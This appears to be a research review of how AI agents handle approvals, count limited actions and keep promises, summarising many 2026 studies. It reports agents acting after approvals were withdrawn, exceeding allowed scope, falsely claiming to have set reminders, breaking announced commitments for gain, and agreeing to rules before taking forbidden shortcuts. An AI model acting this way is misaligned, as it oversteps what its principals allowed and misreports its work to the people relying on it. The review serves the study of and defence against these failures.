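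Restricting each approval to the exact resource reduced attack success rates for the four most affected models to between 1.2% and 3.9%. Some attacks still succeeded because the same command can do something different later, for example if someone edits a script after the user approves it. Limiting approvals to the current task eliminated the attacks, but the agent then had to ask for approval again in every new task.

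### Checking authority when the action takes effect

An approval can become invalid even within a task. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an owner who withdraws approval for a software release after an agent has prepared it. The release files haven't changed, so a check of the files passes and the service publishes them. Santos-Grueiro proposes **commit-time authorisation**, in which the service checks the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the change.

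The service has to check that a single approval satisfies every condition. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then updates the ticket to version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws the second approval. If the service checked each condition separately, it would find a live approval, the one for version 7, and an approval that matches the current version, the one for version 8, even though no live approval covers version 8.

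Such mismatches occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval prompt had left out. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant fact had changed.

A careful model can't replace this check, because it may never receive information that an approval is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through the task. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without valid authority. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some requests.

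| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status on its own. Without a signal, agents could detect only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, which made many of the failures in those cases unavoidable. When the service checked authority at the moment of the change, no unauthorised change went through, whatever the agent did.

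Commit-time authorisation alone can allow a permission to be used more than once. If the manager's approval for invoice 31 is still live after the first payment, a service that checks only whether the approval is live will allow a second payment. The service therefore also needs a way to use up the approval. Where one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, Santos-Grueiro's system issues a short-lived reservation for the exact action, and the second service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. However, a reservation can remain valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws the original approval.

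### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

An agent can also treat a one-off exception as a general rule even when no approval is stored. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger cloud model. The requests included deleting files, some under a legal hold, and issuing refunds, some large enough to need a manager's approval.

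Each test was a queue of ten items. The seventh was restricted, such as a file still under a legal hold. Two versions of the queue differed only in the third item. In one, it resembled the seventh, but someone had lifted its restriction, so the agent was right to act on it. In the other, it was an ordinary item.

The look-alike made violations more common in all 13 models, although for two of them the difference could be due to chance. In the worst case, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. It fell from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and only from 100% to 98.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures come from the settings where each model showed the largest effect, with reasoning turned off.

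The models seem to copy their earlier action. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. When asked before acting whether the restricted item was allowed, most models wrote that it was, so they had misjudged its status rather than knowingly broken the rule.

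Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. But software that knows the true status could block the action instead, as Tian and colleagues point out. They also trained 11 of the models on decisions by a less affected model, using queues that paired a restricted item with a permitted look-alike. This raised the share of runs without a violation to nearly 100% in all 11, though in two of them the improvement didn't carry over to new kinds of task.

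An accounts agent could make the same mistake by treating the manager's approval of one large payment as approval of the next. Checking the agent's past decisions for errors wouldn't reveal the cause, because the earlier payment was correct.

### Does asking every time wear people out?

One-use permissions require asking the user more often, and people may stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review. As 400 reviewers gained experience with code written by agents, their approval rate for it rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over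 the same period.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules work better. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

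The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they also gave less protection. People with standing rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, and even people who were asked about every action blocked only 60%. Those with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful.

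Another way to reduce permission prompts is to let a model answer them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the permitted scope. Most of these actions broke rules that were not stated in the request. When the researchers repeated the checks with the scope written out, for example by naming whose files the agent could delete, the error rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stating the scope clearly at the start can therefore replace many later questions about it, but these tests did not measure whether a checker notices that the agent has already used an approval.

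Software can also ask for confirmation less often without giving the agent broad permission. CapLease doesn't need a new confirmation after a timeout, because the retry uses the slot that the user has already approved. *Trident* lets users add a rule with a limited number of uses, so a manager could allow only two more payments to a supplier. *Trident* also skips the prompt when every input to an action comes from a trusted source. That is reasonable protection against hostile text, but an accidental second payment can also have trusted inputs, so the administrator's policy would have to limit the number of payments.

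Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One developer said they had seen similar requests so often that they "stopped caring", and another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. If an accounts agent turned a tired manager's tenth approval into a standing permission, it would remove the prompts just when the manager had stopped checking them.

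## Keeping count of actions and items

Unlike a one-use permission, many business rules allow or require several actions, so an agent has to keep track of how many it has completed. For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop may be told to limit the number of refunds it issues, to refund every customer in a group, or both.

### Four counting obligations

| Rule | Refund example | What the agent must store | How the agent breaks the rule |
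|---|---|---|---|
| At most k | At most three refunds on its own authority | The number of refunds so far | Issues a fourth |
| At least n | Refunds for at least 40 customers who received a faulty kettle | Which customers have had a refund | Finishes after 39 |
| Exactly n | Refunds for exactly 40 customers in a goodwill trial | Which customers have had a refund | Finishes after 39 or refunds a 41st |
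| At most k in any time window | At most three refunds in any 24 hours | The times of the last three refunds | Issues four within 24 hours |

Let m be the number of qualifying refunds so far. "At most k" allows another refund only if m < k. "At least n" allows the agent to finish only if m ≥ n. "Exactly n" imposes both conditions, with k = n. A minimum usually requires refunds to different customers, so a total is not enough. An agent that has stored only "39 refunds" can't tell whether the next customer on its list is already one of the 39.

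A total is also not enough to enforce a limit of k refunds in any 24 hours. Once the agent has made k refunds, it may issue another only if the kth most recent one is at least 24 hours old. Suppose the limit is three and the agent issued refunds at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and 11:30 p.m. on Monday. A refund at 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday would break the rule, but a counter that resets at midnight would allow it and two more. A counter that never resets would wrongly forbid a refund at 10:15 p.m. on Tuesday, when the first refund is more than 24 hours old. The agent also needs a clock, because a conversation doesn't show how much time has passed unless the harness or a tool adds the time.

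Some rules limit a total amount instead of the number of actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. If a limit applies separately to each customer or supplier, the agent also has to assign every action to the right one.

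The rule must also define what counts. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) allows an agent 60 runs of a prediction program and 600 calls to a language model. Failed predictions and invalid inputs don't count toward the first limit, and a run that succeeds after internal retries counts once. Every model call counts toward the second limit, whatever its purpose.

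A refund that timed out is harder to classify. It is safer to count it when the agent must stay under a maximum, and to leave it out until a receipt arrives when the agent must reach a minimum. If the task requires an exact number, either choice could make the count wrong, so the agent has to find out whether the refund went through. Software quotas raise the same problem. When usage stays unclear, *Agent libOS* (2026) counts the maximum against the quota. *Token Budgets* (2026) notes that a call can push usage over a cap if software checks the cap only after each call.

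### How far models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count the letters in a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a, a". They started with one letter and added one at a time, with a limit of 3,000. The models had no tools, and only the exact number was correct.

Dai and Fan define a model's **counting capacity** as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. They estimate it by fitting two success rates to the model's right and wrong answers, p₁ (above one half) for rows up to length τ and p₂ (below one half) for longer rows. The capacity is the τ that makes the observed results most likely, so one wrong answer at a short length has little effect on the estimate.

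Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. As the rows grew, a model's accuracy typically stayed near 100%, then fell sharply from above 80% to below 20% as the row lengthened by about a tenth of the model's capacity.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
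| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |

Newer models don't consistently count further than older ones. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost count much earlier than Claude Opus 4. The median point at which models lost count rose from 35 for four models released in 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

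Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in counting capacity of zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as much with reasoning on. They also read 697 reasoning records that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible working. In about a third of the 697, the model had rewritten the row or made a numbered list, and counted that instead. One model numbered items up to 1,000, then wrote that this was a simulation and that it still needed to count the actual string.

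The numbers depend on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 when commas separated the letters but only 19 when section signs did. Results from repeated tests of the same model could also differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

### Identical items and named ones

If a model writes "30" partway through a row of identical letters, it can't resume counting from that note, because nothing in the row shows which letter was the thirtieth. Dai and Fan contrast this with values that a model can tie to a particular place in the text. They gave three models a list of additions and subtractions to apply to a starting number, a chain of words in which each pointed to the next, and a table of rules for moving between four states. The table below shows how many steps each model could handle. The researchers stopped at 320 steps, so "320+" means the model had not yet failed.

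| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical letters | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Update a running total | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Follow a chain of words | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Move between four states | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

Claude Sonnet 5 lost count of the letters at 89 but updated a running total 320 times with almost no errors. Each update was a separate line, so the model could write down the new total and find its place again.

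Tool calls are usually more like those updates than like the letters. Every refund has an order number, so an agent can list the orders, number them and check the list against its trace. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents, which had to track the locks on named files, also did much better when they reasoned before acting. An agent with a counting capacity of 50 therefore won't necessarily lose track after 50 refunds.

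An agent that acts without writing such a list may do much worse, because it has to pick out its refunds from among look-ups and emails as well as count them. Dai and Fan tested something similar by mixing the target items with others and asking six open-weight models to answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even for counts that the same models handled easily in a row of identical items.

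Some tool calls also look alike. If an agent adds several $5 credits to one account and the tool returns "success" each time, the results are nearly as hard to tell apart as the letters. A transaction number, or a message such as "credit 3 of 5", would give the agent a way to tell them apart.

Agents make mistakes with long runs of identical items even when they only have to pass them on. Dai and Fan told two models to copy a row of identical letters into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters exactly, then began to leave out 50 to 200 at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 correctly, then began to repeat material. Passing the tool a reference to a stored file would avoid this.

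Some evidence links basic counting to performance on long tasks. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Among 24 models, this estimate correlated with counting capacity even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). They found the relationship by screening 66 benchmarks, and they say they have not shown that agents need this skill. An agent that can run code, or ask the refund service for a list of today's refunds, doesn't need to count from its context.

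### Counts that do not reach the answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters gave wrong counts for a reason other than missing some of the items. Venkatesh asked five models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B always answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14.

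A simple linear model trained on the internal activations recovered the right count almost perfectly, even in the three models that answered wrongly. In each of these three, a component 85% to 93% of the way through the network replaced the right number with the wrong one. Switching off that component changed the wrong answer. Putting commas between the words fixed the answers of two of the three models.

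Dai and Fan looked for the same pattern in six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. For rows longer than a model could count, the number they read from its early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly. The number they read from the last layer fell as the row got longer.

A model may not use a count that researchers can read inside it. Dai and Fan found that changing this count at the last position in the text almost never changed the answer, but shifting it at every item's position from the middle layers onward changed the answer in three of the six models. The internal evidence therefore supports a partial loss of the count between reading the items and giving the answer, but the mechanism in larger models is still unclear.

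Most limits in business rules are small, and models count short lists well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the length of lists of up to 20 letters or words. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters were right 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. The models were much worse at finding an item by its position. In lists of 20, the larger model named the right item only 16% of the time when positions were counted from the end.

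That weakness could matter for a 24-hour limit on refunds, because finding the third most recent refund means locating an item by its position from the end. The agent can avoid this by comparing each refund's timestamp with the current time and counting those from the past 24 hours.

### Limits on tool calls

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could solve problems while obeying limits on their tool calls. It has 200 tasks and 12 kinds of constraint, with about seven in each task. Some cap the total number of calls, the calls to a particular tool or the rounds of interaction. Others restrict, for example, the order of calls or the format of the answer. Software checked every step, ignored calls beyond the total limit and reported any broken constraint to the model.

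None of the nine models completed more than 20% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did best, at 18.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning completed 34.5% when violations it later corrected were allowed, but only 15.5% when they were not. Newer models may do better on both measures.

Of the resource limits, models most often broke the one on total calls. Ye and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, which teaches them to overlook such limits. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 better at respecting limits on particular tools but worse at respecting the limit on total calls, perhaps because it led the model to explore more.

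The overall score is a poor measure of counting, since an agent can also fail by giving a wrong answer or using the wrong format. An agent that exceeds a call limit hasn't necessarily lost count either, because its method may have needed more calls than the rule allowed.

In *BizAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 65 of 150 runs of long business tasks, but it averaged 191 tool calls, compared with 112 in the reference solutions. If each task had allowed only 1.2 times as many calls as its reference solution, just one run would have succeeded, and 40 would have succeeded if it had allowed twice as many. The researchers applied these limits after the runs, so an agent that knew about them might have searched less.

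Agents are also poor at predicting how many more resources they will need, even when they know how much they have used. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed five models the earlier steps of their own runs, along with a summary of usage, and asked them to estimate a range for how much more they would use. In all 20 combinations of model and test environment, the models underestimated this more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still mostly judged success possible after using 60% of the budget.

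Some harnesses show the agent how much of its budget remains. *W&D* (2026), a system for research agents, does this with a countdown. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents divide one budget among six problems. The agents saw how many actions they had used and how many were left, so the test measured planning rather than counting.

Wang and colleagues compared each model's score with the score from the best division of the budget they could calculate afterwards, using the model's results on single problems. The actual score was lower in 71 of 72 comparisons, including those from a second setting in which models had no tools and a budget of output text. A visible balance may be enough for an agent limited to three refunds, but an agent with a limit on tool calls also has to decide which calls are worth making.

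### Reaching a minimum

An agent can break a minimum by stopping too soon. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, use the term **quantitative goal persistence** for continuing until the required number of items is complete. Their benchmark, PushBench, requires an agent to submit at least N different valid items. A separate program, the verifier, checks each one. If D is the set of different items the agent has submitted, and V(x) = 1 means that item x is valid, then

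valid count = |{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}|

The task is complete only when the number of valid, distinct items reaches N. If an agent submits 100 items and 12 are duplicates, at most 88 count towards N. An agent that goes by its number of submissions will stop early.

In the main experiment, agents searched three Python projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that met a description, such as particular source files or tests. Each target had nine tasks, and the agents had 30 to 180 steps, depending on the target. Cai and colleagues varied the software that controlled the agent. The standard version let the agent decide when to stop. A second version rejected any attempt to finish before the verifier had accepted the target number of items. A third version, which tracked progress, also removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to pages the agent had not seen. The table shows results with the agent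 framework LangGraph.

| Control software | GPT-4.1 mini, success | GPT-4.1, success | GPT-5.4, success | GPT-5.4, duplicate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8% | 31% | 17% | 66% |
| Blocks early finish | 3% | 39% | 22% | 74% |
| Standard, with general memory | 6% | 47% | 72% | 0.5% |
| Tracks progress | 72% | 72% | 78% | 0% |

Preventing the agent from finishing early made little difference. It often used the extra steps to submit the same items again. A general memory of the agent's earlier actions and submissions worked nearly as well as the tracking software when the agent used GPT-5.4, but it did not help GPT-4.1 mini.

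The gain from tracking came only partly from better counting. In a further test with GPT-4.1, removing duplicates alone worked no better than blocking an early finish. Recording which search pages the agent had seen raised success to 44%. Success reached 72% only when the software also did part of the agent's work by keeping candidates from earlier searches ready for submission.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Both could ask the verifier for the current status at any time. Each solved seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items but three of nine with a target of 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and the number remaining did not change these results. With a target of 100, Claude Code submitted about 13 more duplicates per task with the checklist than without it,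 while Codex submitted about nine fewer.

The right count was always available to these agents, so arithmetic probably wasn't the main problem. They also found many of the required items in the tasks they failed. With only nine tasks per condition, the size of the drop from 50 to 100 is uncertain.

A second set of tasks required agents to complete 3 to 20 small data checks and edits. The simpler agents completed none of the tasks with the standard software or with a version that blocked an early finish. Software that tracked the backlog raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. But GPT-5.4 had no accepted items in its standard runs, so it can't have failed by losing count near the end. Agents with general memory completed up to half of the tasks without the tracking software, which suggests that the failures also depended on how the simpler agents checked and submitted their work.

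A verifier decides what counts instead of the agent, but it has to give feedback while the agent is still working. This is fairly easy for refunds because the payment service can confirm which customers have received their money. It is harder if a manager asks for at least 20 useful customer complaints but won't judge which are useful until the end. Software could remove duplicates, but it couldn't determine when the agent had found 20 useful complaints.

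## Promises an agent makes and whether it can keep them

Limits and minimums usually come from a user or a business, but an agent can also create an obligation for itself by making a promise. When the accounts agent writes "I'll email you when the payment has gone out" to the supplier who sent invoice 17, the supplier may stop checking its bank account. Sending that email depends on the agent remembering the promise and deciding to keep it, and on software running the agent after the payment has gone out.

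### What a promise consists of

The agent is the debtor of this commitment, and the supplier is the creditor. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) adds a context group, the organisation whose rules govern the promise and which settles disputes about it. The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing about what it promised, or cancels it if the group's rules allow. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure. A new debtor can take over the commitment, and the creditor can assign it to another creditor.

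If the finance manager tells the agent not to send the email about invoice 17, the agent still owes the supplier that email, unless rules that cover both of them let the manager decide.

*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) defines the states a commitment can be in. Suppose the agent promises on Monday that if the payment goes out by Friday, it will email the supplier within a day.

| State | Meaning | Invoice 17 |
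|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor has made the promise | The agent promises the email on Monday |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the debtor now owes the action | The payment goes out at noon on Tuesday |
| Discharged | The debtor has done what it promised | The agent emails the supplier on Tuesday afternoon |
| Violated | The condition came true, but the deadline for the action passed | Noon on Wednesday passes without an email |
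| Expired | The condition did not come true in time | Friday ends without a payment |

The promise can expire only if it has the first deadline, and it can be violated only if it has the second. *Cupid* also identifies each commitment by a business record, such as a payment number. If the agent promises to email a supplier after every payment, each payment creates a new commitment that needs its own email.

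### Plans, offers and claims

An agent's to-do list is not a reliable record of its promises, because a plan is private and a promise is a relationship between two parties. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it can't be planning to board them all. An agent can also have a plan without a commitment, as when it intends to email a supplier but hasn't told anyone.

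An offer binds the agent only if the other party accepts it. In Singh's account, a merchant who offers an item at a price is committed to supplying it if the customer agrees. In their study of empty commitments, Tang and colleagues count questions such as "want me to draft it?" separately from promises, because the user's answer will start the agent again. They also exclude remarks such as "let me check that" when the agent checks at once.

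Singh distinguishes practical commitments, which call for action, from dialectical ones, which vouch that something is true. An agent's claim to have finished a task is dialectical, so a statement like "I've emailed the supplier" can be false as soon as the agent writes it. Many of the reports of success after duplicate payments were false in this way. A promise such as "I'll email the supplier" is practical and can't be broken until the email is due, although it may already be impossible to keep.

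### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent that runs only when a user writes to it can't send a reminder tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry it out. In a **capability failure**, the agent lacks the means, for example when it promises an email but has no email tool. In a **temporal failure**, the action falls due when the agent isn't running and nothing will start it. In an **agentive failure**, the agent promises that a colleague will call back but has no way to pass on the request. Software that knows the agent's setup can detect all three failures from the reply alone.

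An agent that has the right tool still has to use it. A promise is **anchored** if the agent calls an enabling tool in the same turn, such as one that creates a reminder, and **unanchored** if it doesn't. The contents of the call don't matter, so a promise counts as anchored even if the reminder is set for the wrong day. The agent makes a **false claim** when it says it has set a reminder that doesn't exist.

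Tang and colleagues tested agents on 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering a fact for the next session. Each request ran in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each had the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory store, or a way to open tickets for human staff. In half the runs, the prompt also described what the agent could do after its reply.

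With no tools and no such description, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, making empty promises in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 14.8% with a scheduler, 28.8% with memory and 23.7% with tickets. Even without tools, the models honestly declined in 41.2% of responses.

Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses. The rate was low mostly because the model declined and told users how to get what they wanted. It made no false claims in any setup. The comparison with the open models isn't fully controlled, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own, and used a little reasoning while the open models used none.

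The 45.9% rate also depends on which requests people make. The researchers wrote 153 of the requests from templates, and these failed about twice as often as requests from real voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also raised false alarms. After correcting for them, the researchers put the rate at 31.5% or higher.

Unanchored promises were less common. With a scheduler available, the open models made no tool call for 16.4% of the promises that needed one. More than half of these promises came in replies that mainly asked the user for details, such as what time to send the reminder. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

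### Three fixes and the refusals they cause

An agent could avoid empty promises by refusing every request, so Tang and colleagues also measured how often each fix made the open models refuse requests they could have fulfilled. The simplest fix states facts about the agent, such as that it runs only when the user sends a message. A "capability card" adds instructions to call the right tool or say no. The last fix checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table shows changes in percentage points.

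| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the agent can't fulfill any of the requests, so no refusal is needless. With a memory store, rewriting replies raised needless refusals by 5 points. The results may also overstate how well rewriting works, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results.

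None of the fixes reliably made the models use the tools they had. A rewritten reply no longer promises a reminder that the agent hasn't scheduled, but the user still doesn't get a reminder. The accounts agent can keep its promise about invoice 17 while it is working through the other invoices. But if the bank takes two days to confirm the payment and the session has ended by then, the agent needs a scheduler or a message from the bank to start it again.

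### Who may release an agent from a promise

When an agent works for a team, someone other than the creditor may tell it to drop a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines **standing** as the power to release an agent from a particular promise. The creditor has standing, and so does anyone whom the creditor or the operator's policy authorises, but rank alone doesn't confer it.

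The researchers simulated a company chat channel. In a typical episode, Alice asks the agent to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent agrees. Someone then cancels the request, who may be Alice herself, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Either one or twenty steps later, the channel announces that the agenda is final. In some episodes the cancellation is only a hint or a second-hand report. The agent should check a second-hand report with Alice. The results come from the 1,080 episodes, out of 1,440, that the researchers hadn't used to tune their prompts.

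The table shows the results when the agent had no policy on who could cancel. A valid release comes from Alice or the colleague she named.

| Model | Dropped the promise when nobody cancelled | Acted despite a valid release | Dropped the promise for someone without standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
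| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column is needed to interpret the last because Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61% mostly reflects forgetting rather than obeying cancellations. The first column also includes a few episodes where the request left out the text the agent was supposed to post, and some models asked for the text instead of posting.

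Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room a few turns later. The strongest models kept track of cancellations but accepted them too readily. After a colleague directly told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Sol was more careful with colleagues' hints, which it usually checked with Alice.

Every model except Sol also tended to act on a promise that Alice had cancelled if a colleague then said to go ahead after all. These five models acted in 67% to 100% of such runs, compared with 8% for Sol.

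Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and any change to its status. They also tested a policy that only the requester or someone they named could cancel a promise. The table shows how often the agent handled an episode correctly, which included telling Alice when it had acted on someone else's valid cancellation.

| Model | Neither | Policy | Ledger | Both |
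|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

The ledger nearly eliminated actions after a valid release in every model except Llama. But without the policy, which told the agent whose messages could change the ledger, the agents recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of runs, then acted on those entries. Using the ledger and the policy together was clearly better than using the policy alone only for GPT-6 Luna, since the other differences could be due to chance.

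### Breaking a promise for gain

In the chat study, the agent gained nothing by breaking a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games where doing so could be profitable. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $5 − $2 = $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill is $16 and each diner pays $3.20. The diner who switched gains $10 − $3.20 = $6.80, and the others gain $1.80 each.

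Across all the games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took opportunities to gain 72.9% of the time when doing so would not hurt the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would. Most of the models' explanations for breaking a promise showed little or no awareness of breaking it.

These results are weak evidence about whether an agent would break its own promise to a customer. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make them. They also prompted the models to maximise their own payoff, and the rules had no penalty for breaking a promise.

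In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of similar games. In each round, an agent privately planned its action, made a public announcement and then chose what to do. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 0% to 61.9% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick broke 10.2% to 98.6%.

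In the games where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Awareness was low in the one-shot games, but different prompts may explain the gap. The follow-up asked each model both what it planned to do and what it would tell the others, which could lead it to consider giving two different answers.

Breaking an announcement doesn't always cause harm. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Mixing models caused more harm. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to act as if the Claude agents' announcements were binding, and it earned an average of $0.02 per round compared with $2.62 for the Claude agents.

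GPT-5.2 was much more reliable with people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people repeatedly played a game with the model in which each side could cooperate or exploit the other. The model opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten matches, followed the rules it stated and rarely exploited its partner first. A model that often breaks its promises in one game can therefore be reliable in another.

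### Asking an agent whether it will comply

A company might ask an agent to confirm that it will follow a rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that confirmation predicts compliance. They asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave them workplace decisions and pushed back on their choices. All three models stated a strong commitment to compliance in every one of 5,760 runs. In the standard setup, the models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every agent gave the same assurance, it couldn't help a company identify which runs would break the rules.

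The gap between what an agent promises and what it does can be much larger when a tool offers a shortcut. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time and not to use scripts or other agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials, then took the shortcut each time. Removing the shortcut tools raised compliance from 0% to about 75%. Compliance varied by task and reached 97% for keeping an audit trail. Shin argues that training which rewards only an agent's words makes such gaps inevitable. That argument doesn't cover training that also scores tool calls, and the models in the experiment are now old.

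Some apparent gaps between what agents say and what they do come from how researchers measure them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. Two models appeared to contradict themselves in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases when software tried to extract their decisions from ordinary prose, but in 0.7% and 1.8% when they marked their decisions with an explicit tag. An agent's stated decision about its next action is therefore a much better guide to what it will do than a general assurance given in advance.

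### Matching the remedy to the cause

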